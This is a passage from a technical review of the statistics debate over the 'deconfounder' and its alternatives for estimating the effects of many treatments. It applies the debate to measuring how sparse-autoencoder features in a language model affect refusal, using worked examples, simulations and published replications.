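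Pinpointing replaces this ambiguity with another. Suppose the pattern occurs only on harmful prompts, and the model refuses 80 percent of the harmful prompts that contain it. The refusal rate for harmless prompts with the pattern could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because no such prompts exist. If the two groups count equally, the average refusal rate could therefore be anything from 40 to 90 percent. D'Amour proved that overlap fails in this way whenever the treatments come to determine the confounder as their number grows.

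### What made the 50-feature example work

The invented example with 50 features in the previous section recovered the true effects without contradicting the theorem, because the regression there assumed that the effects of the features and the concept add up. Imai and Jiang, in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, work out when such an assumption is enough. The effects are identified if the factor model is unique, the outcome is additive, and the expected value of the concept given the features is not a linear function of those features.

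The expected value of the concept given the features is linear in the two normal worlds, which is why they can't be told apart. It generally isn't linear with on/off features and two classes of prompt. At the firing rates used earlier, a prompt with zero, one, two or three of three features on has a 1.5, 20, 80 or 98.5 percent chance of being harmful, respectively. In the regression, the resulting curve in the outcome counts as an effect of the concept, because the features can't produce a curve on their own in an additive model.

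A real network could easily produce one. With 50 features, the bend is almost a step: prompts with more than half of the features on are nearly always harmful, and the rest are nearly always harmless. Suppose that the unrecorded routes do nothing, and that a later layer instead adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal whenever more than 25 features are on. The records would look almost the same. The regression would still give the weapon feature a b of 0, and switching off that feature alone would still make almost no difference. But switching off all the features except A1 on a harmful prompt would lower the log-odds by 2 in this version and by 0 in the original, so in this version the supposed bystanders would, as a group, be causes of refusal.

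Ogburn and colleagues make the general point that a function of the treatments may also operate after them, even if it equals a variable that precedes them. In *Comment* (2019), D'Amour returns to the risk of relying on the model's form. The records alone cannot identify the effects, so an assumption that does identify them must contain something the records cannot test. A researcher would therefore need to believe that the additive model describes how the network produces refusals, not just that it fits the records well.

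### Features that matter only together

Ogburn and colleagues also directly dispute the inference from independence to unconfoundedness. Features can be independent of one another, and each can be independent of a potential outcome, while the features together determine that outcome. Their example in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* uses exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true.

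In an invented example, a company sets up a chat model to refuse any question that is not in the same language as its instructions. The instructions and the question are each in French half the time, independently, and otherwise in English. Feature A1 fires when the instructions are in French, and A2 fires when the question is in French, so the model refuses when exactly one of them is on. The model refuses half the time whether A1 is on or off, and the same is true of A2, but the two features together predict every refusal.

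Two explanations fit these records. Later layers may compare the two features, so that the features cause refusals, but only jointly. Or later layers may get the two languages from other activations, and the features have no effect at all. Under the second explanation, changing the features would not change any prompt's outcome, yet the features jointly predict that outcome perfectly, so the confounding is complete. But A1 and A2 are independent without any adjustment, so a factor model finds nothing to adjust for. A regression that allowed the features to interact would then attribute all the refusals to them.

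The published counterexample is abstract and has this second structure, with a potential outcome in place of the refusal and an unrelated coin flip as the substitute confounder. In a companion example, the features are independent only given the substitute confounder Z, because they take the values 0 and 1 when Z is 0, and 0 and 2 when Z is 1. The exclusive-or pattern remains after adjusting for Z.

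Wang and Blei answer that neither example satisfies pinpointing. The features don't determine an unrelated coin flip, and in the companion example a prompt with both features at 0 could have either value of Z. They also say the companion example violates their refined 2020 assumption, which requires some separator to make the features jointly independent of the potential outcomes. They grant that it satisfied the 2019 wording, which considered the features one at a time. The companion example therefore exposed a gap in the original statement.

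In another variant, Ogburn and colleagues let the substitute equal a third treatment, A3, which makes it a function of the treatments. Wang and Blei reply that a pinpointed substitute cannot depend on only one treatment. Ogburn and colleagues had already suggested avoiding this objection by computing the substitute from many additional treatments and asking only about A1 and A2. The refined assumption also excludes this version, but only by stipulating that a separator removes all the confounding. The theorem is then valid, but the assumption is no easier to verify. In the language example, no analysis of how the features vary together would show which activations the later layers use.

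### Splitting a shared confounder

The contradiction argument for the deconfounder assumed that if Z fails to capture a shared confounder, at least two features will move together among prompts with the same Z. Ogburn and colleagues describe an exception. Suppose that, among such prompts, harmfulness is the sum of hostile intent and dangerous subject matter, which vary independently. One feature responds only to intent, another only to subject matter, and refusal depends on the sum. The two features are then independent at a fixed Z, even though harmfulness affects both of them and refusal.

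They call their version of this example pathological, but they expect counterexamples of some sort to be the rule. Wang and Blei reply that a pinpointed substitute cannot split a shared confounder. Ogburn and colleagues are not persuaded, because the 2019 paper defines a shared confounder as it is before any adjustment, which does not prevent it from splitting afterwards.

Imai and Jiang point out that several single-cause confounders can be redescribed as one shared confounder with several components, and vice versa. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the causal structure. This weakens the argument that, with thousands of features, any important concept must affect more than one. Harmfulness as a whole may affect hundreds of recorded features, while one component of it affects a single feature and also affects the output by another route. To rule that out, a researcher would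 need to know a good deal about how the model computes refusals, which is what the study was meant to find out.

### The conflict between pinpointing and overlap

Most of Wang and Blei's replies depend on pinpointing. In an April 2020 update, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that pinpointing and the refined assumption together make the substitute sufficient to control for confounding, but argued that this repair invalidates the theorems about effects.

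If the features determine Z exactly, so that Z = f(A), a prompt with feature values a can only have z = f(a). But the adjustment formula averages over every value of z, so it also requires the average outcome for prompts that combine a with other values of z, and those prompts cannot exist. Ogburn and colleagues compare this to asking for the average of Y when A is 1 and A² is 10. In the 50-feature example, the formula would require the average log-odds of refusal for prompts that have the features of a recipe request but belong to the harmful class, which is impossible because the features define the class.

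Ogburn and colleagues accept that an outcome model could get around the problem by extrapolating beyond the data, as long as f(A) is only a stand-in for a separate variable U. A harmful prompt with unusually innocent features would then be rare but conceivable. If U is the same as f(A), no such prompt is conceivable, and the regression has nothing to extrapolate to. Imai and Jiang had raised a related objection in 2019, that the overlap assumption concerned the true confounder, whereas the method adjusts for an estimate computed from the treatments. They concluded that only a restricted set of effects is identifiable.

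Wang and Blei accept that a pinpointed substitute violates overlap for the full set of treatments, but they consider this separate from confounding. For studying single features, the important theorem is the one about changing a subset of the treatments, which they illustrate with a Z equal to a weighted sum of all the features.

The features in that illustration are not independent once the weighted sum is fixed, because any one of them can be calculated exactly from the sum and the others. Ogburn and colleagues had warned more generally that holding a common effect of several variables fixed usually makes them depend on one another. A finite list of features can pinpoint Z exactly and also be exactly independent given Z only if each value of Z has its own separate region of feature values.

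D'Amour points out in his *Comment* that if the chosen features can take all their values at every Z, the remaining features must determine Z without them. The researcher can then adjust for the remaining features directly and doesn't need the factor model to calculate the effect. For example, to estimate the effect of the weapon feature, the researcher would compare prompts that match on the other 49 features.

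D'Amour suggests using the factor model as a screening tool instead. A researcher would look for a function of the features that makes them conditionally independent, test whether it does, and estimate effects only where the test shows that the confounding is effectively observed. This approach still assumes there are no single-cause confounders, and the researcher can end up concluding that no estimate is possible. D'Amour also warns that conditional independence is very hard to test, so passing is weak evidence of independence unless the test would probably have detected any dependence.

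### What both sides accept

The dispute is narrower than it was in 2019. Wang and Blei's current theory does not derive unconfoundedness from independence alone, and they say no one can check its assumption that some separator captures all the confounding. Their critics accept that this assumption and pinpointing are together enough to remove confounding, and both sides accept that overlap then fails for the full list of treatments.

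The critics accept that similar methods work in genetics. Ogburn and colleagues argue that these methods work because they capture the structure that shared ancestry gives to both the genetic variants and the trait. In their view, independence among the variants is a by-product of capturing that structure, and a different variable that made the variants independent without capturing it would fail. Wang and Blei give independence a larger role, because it defines which confounders the method targets and keeps variables affected by several treatments out of the substitute confounder. The two sides also still disagree about whether the original theorems on causal effects hold.

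Not all later papers reflect this criticism. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) still describes the framework as restoring point identification, meaning that the data determine a single value for the effect. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) reports that deconfounder-based methods generally lack this guarantee unless they restrict the form of the model. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) obtains unique effects from three or more conditionally independent treatments by making parametric assumptions about both the treatments and the outcome.

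## The case for plain regression

A researcher may not need the deconfounder even if all its assumptions hold. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023), in *Naive regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, prove that under those assumptions an ordinary regression of the outcome on all the treatments also approaches the true effects as the number of treatments grows. When they reran the deconfounder's published simulations, neither method consistently beat the other. The proofs and simulations first appeared in a July 2020 draft of the same title, and the journal version keeps its main conclusions.

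### Why the substitute adds no information

The substitute ẑ is a function of the features, f(A), so a regression that already includes the features learns nothing new from it:

E[Y | A, ẑ] = E[Y | A, f(A)] = E[Y | A]

At best, the factor model finds a useful way to transform the features.

In the linear model, a regression on both the features and ẑ has no unique solution, as the two-world example in the previous section showed. Grimmer and colleagues attribute the published studies' answers to two methods. One is to draw ẑ at random from its estimated distribution instead of using its average, because the added noise makes the solution unique. With unlimited data, this method has exactly the same bias as plain regression. The other is to penalise large coefficients, which adds bias by shrinking the estimates. In the two-world example, Grimmer and colleagues' formula for the penalised version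 gives an estimate of 0.2 for every feature in both worlds, while the true effects are 0 in world A and 0.25 in world B.

### How the error shrinks

Suppose a concept U has variance 1, and a one-unit increase in U raises each of m features by an amount a. Each feature also has its own noise with variance s. U adds gU to the outcome by unrecorded routes. Plain regression leaves out U, so the features' coefficients absorb whatever part of gU the features can predict. The features are interchangeable, so each coefficient is wrong by the same amount, d.

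Least squares chooses d so that each feature has the same covariance with d(A1 + … + Am) as with gU. Its covariance with gU is ag. Its covariance with the sum of the features is its own variance, a² + s, plus a² for each of the other m − 1 features, which makes s + ma². So d(s + ma²) = ag, and

d = ag / (s + ma²)

With a = s = g = 1, the error is 1/(1 + m).

| Features | Error in the effect of one feature | Error in the effect of raising all features by 1 |
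|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 100/101 |

The numbers in the middle column shrink for the same reason that Wang and Blei give for trusting their substitute confounder. With 100 features, U can be estimated almost exactly from the other 99, so holding those 99 fixed nearly holds U fixed. The regression does this without a factor model.

A small error can still mislead a researcher who sorts features by statistical significance. In the invented refusal data with 50 features, plain regression gives each of the 49 features that have no effect a coefficient of about 0.06. With a million prompts, that is more than a hundred standard errors from zero, so a researcher using a significance test would conclude that all 49 cause refusal. The researcher would have to sort by coefficient size instead, but how large a spurious coefficient can be depends on g, which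 is not in the records.

### Strong infinite confounding

The error vanishes only if ma² grows without limit. Grimmer and colleagues call the general condition strong infinite confounding. It requires that, as the number of treatments grows and the number of confounders stays fixed, the sum of each confounder's squared loadings tends to infinity. This means each concept must keep affecting more features as features are added, and its influence on them must not fade too quickly.

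They prove that pinpointing requires this condition in the linear model. With equal loadings, the variance left in U once the features are known is s/(s + ma²), which goes to zero only if ma² goes to infinity. D'Amour's example, with loadings proportional to 1/√m, fails the condition because ma² stays constant as m grows. Loadings of 1/j² for the jth feature also fail, because their squares sum to about 1.08. If s and g are 1, the error for the first feature in this second example is 0.50 when it is the only one recorded and 0.48 when infinitely many are.

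With several concepts, the draft's condition that each concept's squared loadings have an infinite sum is not quite enough. Suppose hostile intent and dangerous subject matter each raise every feature by 1, except that subject matter raises the first feature by 2, and only subject matter affects refusal. Both concepts meet the condition, but the features after the first depend only on the total of the two concepts, apart from noise, so the first feature remains confounded. If the noise variance and g are both 1, the error in its coefficient settles at 1/3. The draft's more general theorem rules this case out by assuming pinpointing outright.

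Strong infinite confounding replaces the ban on single-cause confounders with a much stricter ban on confounders that affect only a finite number of treatments. If a concept affects ten features out of 10,000, with a = s = g = 1, the error on those ten stays at 1/11, and the other 9,990 do not reduce it. Any real list of features is finite, so some error always remains. Grimmer and colleagues prove that some error also remains with the deconfounder when the features vary continuously and the confounder's contribution adds to theirs. Noise in the features makes ẑ differ from U, and the regression attributes part of the difference to the features, barring exact cancellations.

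### The general theorem

The main theorem extends the result beyond linear factor models. It assumes that the treatments vary continuously, that they pinpoint Z, that Z captures the confounding, and that each treatment has a constant effect. Under these assumptions, for any finite set of treatments, any deconfounder that converges to the true effects gives the same estimates in the limit as a flexible plain regression.

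The proof relies on the fact that pinpointing Z takes infinitely many treatments, so after a few are removed, the rest still determine Z. A researcher can therefore estimate the weapon feature's effect on refusal by predicting both the feature and refusal from all the other features, then regressing the refusal residuals on the feature residuals. Subtracting the predictions removes everything Z contributes, without requiring an estimate of Z. D'Amour's suggestion of comparing prompts that match on the other 49 features uses the same idea.

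The two predictions must be flexible because Z may be related to the features in a complicated way, and the draft acknowledges that this takes a lot of data. A factor model of the right form might need less. Grimmer and colleagues conjecture that it could be more efficient when the treatments vary along only a few dimensions, but they know of no simulation that has shown this. SAE features are also exactly zero on most prompts, so they don't meet the theorem's assumption of continuous variation. The theorem can still guide their analysis, but its result isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

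### One feature or a whole concept

Researchers often want to move many features at once. In steering, they add a direction to a running model's activations so that it behaves as if a concept were present. The right-hand column of the table applies to such changes. The errors of the individual features all have the same sign, and their sum, m/(1 + m), tends to 1 as m grows. In general, the sum tends to g/a. If each feature rises by a, the amount one unit of U would raise it, the error tends to g, the concept's entire contribution by other routes.

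In the refusal data with 50 features, suppose a researcher switches features on in harmless prompts until each fires 80 percent of the time, as it does on harmful prompts, instead of 20 percent. Only A1 has an effect, so the average log-odds of refusal rise by 0.6 × 5 = 3. Plain regression predicts a rise of about 4.9. The extra 1.9 is almost all of g, which is 2 in this example. In the data, high values on all 50 features almost always come with a harmful request, so the regression's estimate of the features' effects includes the effect the request has by other routes, even though steering leaves the request unchanged.

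This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only a finite set of effects, while the number of features being steered grows with m. A method can therefore be very accurate about whether a single feature matters and still predict poorly what happens when the whole concept is steered, or when a whole cluster of features is switched off to stop refusals.

The linear deconfounder does no better. The two-class version from the earlier example would predict the correct rise of 3, but only because the effects in that example are additive. A plain regression could use the same assumption by including a term for whether more than half of the features are on.

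### Leaving the other features out

A version called the subset deconfounder regresses the outcome on ẑ and only the features of interest. Geneticists often do this with one variant at a time. The method corresponds to Wang and Blei's theorem about changing some of the treatments, and it usually avoids the tie between ẑ and the features. But the omitted features still affect the outcome, and adjusting for ẑ does not fully remove their dependence on the included features.

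When ẑ comes from principal components and the loadings are equal, the estimate for a feature, with unlimited prompts, equals the feature's own effect minus the average effect of all the others. If every feature has the same effect, every estimate is zero, and a researcher would conclude that none of the features affects refusal.

Grimmer and colleagues simulated this case with every true effect equal to 10. The subset deconfounder's error stayed at 10 whether there were 3 treatments or 200. Over the same range, plain regression's error fell from 0.333 to 0.011, close to the 0.010 of a regression that included the true confounder. When the true effects shrank towards zero as treatments were added, the subset deconfounder's error also fell, from 0.611 to 0.033.

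This does little damage when sorting features if nearly all the recorded features have no effect, because the average effect of the others is then close to zero and the estimate is close to the truth. But the researcher would be relying on a belief that most effects are zero, rather than on anything the factor model found.

### Repeating the simulations

Grimmer and colleagues repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and tutorials. They used up to 100,000 random data sets, whereas several of the original simulations reported results from only one. The table gives root-mean-square errors from four of the designs.

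| Design | Plain regression | Deconfounder | Confounder known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs, error for the ineffective one | 0.125 | 0.690 | 0.032 |
| Fifty drugs, ten of them effective | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Logistic tutorial, first treatment | 0.211 | 0.269 | not given |
| Genetics, 5,000 variants | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 |

In the two-drug design, the deconfounder did badly because ẑ nearly duplicated the treatments, which made the estimates unstable. Adding a penalty on large coefficients cut the error for the drug with no true effect from 0.690 to 0.031, well below plain regression's error. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, which was the correct value here. When Grimmer and colleagues changed the true effect to −0.3, the error rose to 0.191, worse than plain regression. A penalised method can therefore look good at finding null treatments, such as features with no causal effect,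 simply because it makes most estimates small.

In the logistic tutorial, the original code added a little random noise to ẑ so that the treatments no longer determined it exactly. With a hundredth of that noise, the deconfounder's error rose to 16.6, and with ten times the original amount it fell to 0.212, practically the same as plain regression's. The tutorial's single data set was a lucky one, since the deconfounder did as well as it had there in only 8 percent of repetitions.

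The genetics result is weak evidence against the deconfounder. Wang and Blei could not share the original genetic data, so the replication used synthetic data instead. On that data, even a regression that included the true confounder did no better than plain regression, so no method of adjustment could have shown much of an advantage. Grimmer and colleagues also put the largest gain in Wang and Blei's own genetics simulations at only 3 percent, but Wang and Blei list errors of 0.496 and 0.412 for one design, which implies a larger gain.

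The last two designs gave mixed results. In a tutorial with squared terms, the deconfounder did well at the original settings but much worse than plain regression when the two treatments had a moderate negative correlation. A plain regression with the right interaction term did at least as well as the deconfounder throughout. In the smoking study, Grimmer and colleagues fitted the same factor models to the same data four times, changing only the random seed. For one model that Wang and Blei had highlighted, the error in the estimated effect of the first treatment ranged from 12 percent below that of plain regression to about 30 percent above it. That model had two hidden components for two treatments, enough to reproduce the treatments exactly, so its results depend heavily on noise in the fitting.

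### Whether the predictive check gives a warning

To test Wang and Blei's predictive check, Grimmer and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations of 100 treatments that depended nonlinearly on the confounder. They fitted a deep exponential family and used it in the subset deconfounder. Fits that passed the check had about the same average error as fits that failed, though some passing fits had very large errors and some failing fits had small ones. On average, the passing fits had 5.8 times the error of plain regression, while a two-component principal components model had 1.8 times the error of plain regression.

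This failure is unsurprising for the subset deconfounder, because its error depends on the effects of the omitted treatments and the check does not use the outcome. The experiment provides weaker evidence about the full deconfounder, which it did not include. The objection to the full deconfounder is that the check is a poor test of conditional independence, as Imai and Jiang also argued.

The replication also found that the original smoking code replaced the hidden values with zeros and then fitted the factor model as if the zeros were real data. The scores of 0.03 and 0.12, which had seemed to separate a bad factor model from a good one, are therefore unreliable.

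### Stan Lee's cameos

The film study shows how the remaining confounding can distort estimates in real data. Grimmer and colleagues used Wang and Blei's saved factor-model output to list the estimated effect of each of the 901 actors. The largest was for Stan Lee, the comic-book writer whose brief appearances in Marvel films total about 200 seconds. The deconfounder estimated that his presence multiplied a film's revenue by 9.29, or 15.5 billion dollars across all his films. Plain regression gave 9.31, so the substitute confounder had changed almost nothing. After a new fit of the factor model, Courteney Cox had the largest effect, with a multiplier of 15.3, and Lee dropped out of the top 25.

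They then ran a plain regression that also included each film's budget. Lee again dropped out of the top 25, so his estimated factor was below 2.64. The estimate for John Ratzenberger, a voice actor in many Pixar films, fell from 9.26 to 3.55, and Leonardo DiCaprio's fell from 5.50 to 3.41. Budget is an imperfect control because hiring a star raises it, so adjusting for it may hide part of the star's real effect. But this can hardly explain the change for Lee, who appears for only a few seconds.

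A large budget affects the casting of many actors, so it is the kind of shared confounder the deconfounder is meant to find. The deconfounder probably failed partly because each film has a small cast, which gives limited information about the budget. SAE features may have a similar problem, since only a few dozen are active on any token. Grimmer and colleagues don't recommend either method for real-world use or consider either a substitute for careful research design.

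### The reply from the deconfounder's authors

Wang and Blei do not appear to have published a reply to the theorem. Their restatement of the theory came out in March 2020, four months before the draft. In July 2020, they and their colleague Linying Zhang posted revised code, with notes on the smoking, genetics and film studies titled *Reference implementation of the deconfounder*. In the notes, they thank Grimmer, Knox and Stewart and confirm that the fault in the smoking code was real and that they have fixed it. They also acknowledge the criticism that the film estimates can be unreasonable without measured background variables, which users can include in the new code. They add that the 2019 tests on unusual films already included such variables, but the estimates for individual actors did not.

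In slides for a May 2022 talk, Wang and Blei list the criticism of the film study under "single cause confounding". If a single-cause confounder inflated Lee's estimate, the method's assumptions did not cover his case. But budget is not a single-cause confounder, and including it removed most of his apparent effect.

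## The case for adding a further assumption

With one shared concept, a linear model and normal noise, the data leave only one number undetermined, which is g, the concept's contribution to the outcome through unrecorded routes. The factor model shows how strongly each feature tracks the concept, and this determines the relative sizes of plain regression's biases across the features. The overall size of those biases depends on g, so any further assumption that fixes g also fixes every feature's effect.

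*Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proposes two assumptions, either of which would do this. One is that at least half of the features that share the hidden confounder have no effect on the outcome, though the researcher need not know which. The other is that the researcher has recorded an auxiliary variable related to the features or the confounder but with no direct effect on the outcome. Both methods need only the joint distribution of the concept and the features, not the concept's value on each prompt, so they work with a finite number of features and avoid the conflict between pinpointing and overlap. Elizabeth Ogburn, one of the deconfounder's main critics, is a co-author of the paper.

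### A majority of inactive features

Suppose one concept drives four features, and all the loadings, the noise variances (including the outcome's) and g equal 1. Plain regression then overstates each effect by 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If most of the features have no effect, the coefficient that most of them share equals this bias, and subtracting it from all four coefficients gives the true effects. The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

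| True effects | Plain regression | Majority value | After subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 | none | undecided |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |

In the last row, the rule gets every feature wrong. It assigns no effect to the three real causes and a negative effect to the only bystander.

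When the loadings differ, the biases differ too, but the factor model gives their proportions. Dividing each coefficient by the feature's weight in the best prediction of the concept gives the same ratio for all inactive features.

The exact limit is slightly stricter than half. If q hidden concepts drive C of the recorded features, at most (C − q)/2 of those features may affect the outcome. With four features and one concept, the limit is 1.5, so only the first row of the table qualifies. The limit depends on q because several concepts leave several numbers undetermined, and a wrong choice of those numbers can still make a few inactive features look inactive. C excludes features that the concepts don't drive. An SAE with 32,768 features surely has thousands that don't affect refusal, but they count toward the majority only if they respond to harmfulness.

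Miao and colleagues need two more conditions, equivalence and completeness. Equivalence means every model of the permitted type that reproduces the features' joint distribution is the true model with the hidden concept relabelled. The relabelling is harmless because adjusting for a relabelled concept removes the same confounding. In a linear factor model with q hidden concepts, equivalence requires at least 2q + 1 features, and each concept must drive at least three of them. Completeness means any variation in the hidden concepts shows up in the features. Here, any q of the driven features must reflect every change in the q concepts when the other features stay fixed.

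SAE features are likely to violate completeness, because training encourages each one to respond to something narrow. Two features that respond only to harmfulness carry no information about a second concept, such as politeness. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (Shi, Kong and Wang, 2025) weakens the condition so that any q + r features must cover all the concepts, but the limit on active features then falls to (p − q − r)/2, where p is the total number of features. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts each drive ten separate features. A set of 990 features can leave out all ten features for one concept, so q + r has to be 991, and the limit is four active features out of 1,000.

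The limit is so low because only the ten harm features contain information about the bias that harmfulness causes. If five or more of them affect refusal, the inactive ones are no longer a majority, however many cookery features are inactive. So the assumption must hold separately for each concept.

### Whether most harm features leave refusal alone

There is some reason to expect that some of a concept's features are inactive, and the apology feature in Kazei's study may be one of them. But the study leaves most of the features in its cluster undecided, so it can't show that inactive features are the majority. Harm features are also a poor place to look for such a majority, because they are the features that a computation producing refusals would be most likely to use.

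Effects of exactly zero are unlikely, because a later layer that responds to one direction in activation space also responds a little to every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Two random directions in an activation with 2,048 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and features with related meanings may overlap much more. Shi and colleagues tested a similar situation on simulated gene data, where the main effects were 0.5. They replaced the zero effects of 99 percent of the variants with random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and their method still worked well.

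Those small effects averaged out to zero, but related features could all push refusal in the same direction. In the four-feature example, if each inactive feature really had an effect of 0.05, the rule would subtract 0.25 and every estimate would be 0.05 too low. The more similar the harm features' effects are, the more of their real influence the rule removes as bias.

Feature splitting is a further problem, because a larger SAE often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. An SAE with one active feature and three inactive ones is within the limit. If a larger SAE splits the active feature into three active ones, three of the six features are active, which exceeds the limit of 2.5, and the guarantee is lost. If it splits an inactive feature into three instead, only one of the six is active. So whether the assumption holds depends on the SAE, even when the language model is the same.

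A researcher could also record several behaviours, such as refusal, reply length and reply language. *Specificity* is the old epidemiological idea that a cause tends to affect particular outcomes and not others. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) uses this idea in a linear model with several treatments and outcomes. The model does not assume the factor structure and lets the treatments affect one another. Many features plausibly influence only a few behaviours, though a broad concept such as harmfulness may well affect most of them.

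### Simulations of the majority rule

Miao and colleagues estimate the missing numbers by minimising the median squared difference between the regression coefficients and the predicted biases, which keeps a minority of active features from distorting the fit. They simulated eight treatments, seven of which shared two confounders, so the limit on active treatments among the seven was 2.5. With two of the seven active, the estimates had little bias, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effects 94 to 99 percent of the time. When they exceeded the limit by giving two more treatments an effect of 0.2, the method became biased, sometimes more than plain regression.

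Shi and colleagues instead search for the values that make the most effects zero. In their simulation of 13 treatments and three confounders, the limit for their method was five active treatments, while the theory for Miao and colleagues' estimator covers only four. Both methods still worked with one active treatment more than their limit, but with more than six, both did worse than plain regression.

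A larger simulation comes closer to the task of sorting features. It had 300 observations and between 300 and 1,000 treatments, five of them active. Shi and colleagues compared their method with the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Both found all five active treatments, but the lasso also flagged between 9 and 22 percent of the inactive ones, while their method flagged fewer than one in 100,000. Adding the deconfounder's substitute to the lasso improved it only slightly. The results changed little when the treatments' noise terms were moderately dependent or when the assumed number of confounders was off by one.

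This is strong evidence that the majority rule can sort treatments when very few are active. However, every simulated treatment responded to all three confounders, so hundreds of inactive treatments helped reveal each bias. With narrow SAE features, perhaps only a handful of inactive features would help reveal each one.

### A variable that cannot affect the outcome

The auxiliary variable works like an extra feature that the researcher knows to be inactive, so a majority of the features need not be inactive. Suppose people rate the harmfulness of each prompt, and the rating equals U plus noise with variance 1. The language model never receives the rating, so the rating can't affect refusal. But a regression of the outcome on the four features and the rating gives the rating a coefficient of 1/6, which is entirely bias. The rating tracks U exactly as well as each feature does, so each feature's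 coefficient is also 1/6 too high. Subtracting 1/6 from each recovers the true effects, even if all four features are active.

An instrument, a variable that changes the features but is unrelated to the concept, can serve the same purpose. Suppose it raises only the first feature, by one unit. If two prompts have the same feature values, harmfulness is less likely to explain those values in the prompt with the higher instrument value, so the regression gives the instrument a coefficient of −0.2. We can work out g from the size of this coefficient. Standard instrumental-variable methods need at least as many instruments as treatments, whereas Miao and colleagues' method needs only as many auxiliary variables as hidden concepts.

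In their simulation of six treatments and two confounders, two instruments were enough, and the confidence intervals contained the true effects 94 to 97 percent of the time. Assuming one confounder instead of two biased the estimates. When the instruments had direct effects of 0.2 to 0.3 on the outcome, every method they compared was biased, and none was clearly better than the rest.

Ratings are a credible auxiliary variable for a language model, as are the features of a second model that reads the same prompts. Neither can affect the first model's output. They must also carry no information about refusal beyond what the recorded features and the shared concepts provide, which is harder to guarantee. For example, a rater might react to whether a request is illegal, and the model might use illegality through activations that the researcher has not recorded. The factor model would then have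 to include illegality as another hidden concept.

Some of the thousands of candidates from a second model would certainly fail this test. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) allows some candidates to be invalid without the researcher knowing which, but it still needs a separate, valid proxy for the confounder that is linked to the treatment only through the confounder. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) tries to pick valid proxies from the data when there are several treatments and some proxies affect the outcome.

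Instruments are harder to find. A random change to the prompt, such as British instead of American spelling, alters activations at many token positions and can affect the output without passing through the recorded features. Adding random noise to one feature inside the model would mostly avoid this problem, but a researcher who can intervene in this way could measure the feature's effect directly.

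### Obesity in mice

Miao and colleagues tried both methods on data from 227 mice. The treatments were the activity levels of 17 genes, the outcome was body weight, and five gene variants served as instruments. With one hidden confounder, four genes had significant effects under both methods and under plain regression. But a standard test rejected the assumption that one confounder was enough.

With two confounders, the auxiliary-variable method still found four significant genes, but only two were among the original four. The majority method found two. With three, neither found any. Miao and colleagues conclude that three or more hidden confounders could explain the whole association between these genes and weight.

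This sensitivity is a serious concern for work on language models, because prompts vary in far more than three ways and nobody knows how many shared concepts drive the features in a given layer. A study of refusal would have more data than the study of 227 mice, so its estimates might not become indistinguishable from noise as these did, but they could still change with the number of concepts.

### Features as proxies for one another

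D'Amour suggested collecting extra proxies, variables that the hidden confounder affects. In *Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei argue that the treatments themselves can serve as proxies. They divide the treatments into three groups. The first contains those whose effects the researcher wants to estimate, and the second serves as an ordinary proxy for the confounder. Some function of the third group must have no effect on the outcome, so that it can act as a null proxy. Completeness conditions also require the null proxy to vary with the confounder, and the ordinary proxy to vary with the null proxy.

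The function can exist even when every treatment affects the outcome. Wang and Blei give the example of heart attacks whose risk depends on the ratios between two kinds of cholesterol and a blood fat. Certain products of the same quantities may then have no effect on the risk. In a language model, it is quite plausible that later layers respond only to the sum of two harm features, in which case the difference between them has no effect. But if harmfulness raises both features equally, it cancels out of the difference, which then carries no information about the concept and fails the completeness condition.

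Wang and Blei also say that the researcher need not know the function, and that two inactive treatments are enough to identify each individual effect. The four-feature example contradicts this. Let the true effects be 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, with g and all the noise variances equal to 1. Plain regression gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Effects of 0, 0, −0.2 and −0.2 give exactly the same records if g is 2 and the outcome noise has variance 0.4. Both versions have two inactive features and satisfy the completeness conditions, but the inactive features are different in each. The researcher must either know that a particular feature is inactive, which would make it an auxiliary variable, or assume that most features are inactive.

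### Assumptions about the form of the model

The 2026 study *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* assumes that the confounder has a limited number of categories. It also requires at least three groups of treatments independent of one another within each category. Tensor decomposition uses the joint pattern of the three groups to recover the size of each category and the distribution of the treatments in it. The method then calculates each unit's probability of belonging to each category, regresses the outcome on the treatments weighted by those probabilities, and averages the results over the categories.

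Each category can have its own treatment effects, so a feature may matter more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This is more realistic than the additive model in the earlier 50-feature example, but the researcher must still assume a form for how the outcome depends on the features.

In simulations with two categories and three treatments, the estimates approached the true values as the sample grew. The study's real-data example estimates the effect of smoking in pregnancy on birth weight, using three proxies for social class instead of several treatments. The estimated effects are negative in all three classes, but none is more than 1.5 standard deviations from zero. This example is weak support for the method, and it does not test the version with several treatments, which a study of features would use.

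For refusal, the categories would be types of prompt. Two categories, harmful and harmless, would rarely be enough. Ten independent yes-or-no concepts produce 1,024 categories, and giving each of 1,000 features a separate effect in each category requires about a million coefficients. The method looks credible for a narrow set of prompts built to differ in one or two ways, but much less credible for ordinary traffic.

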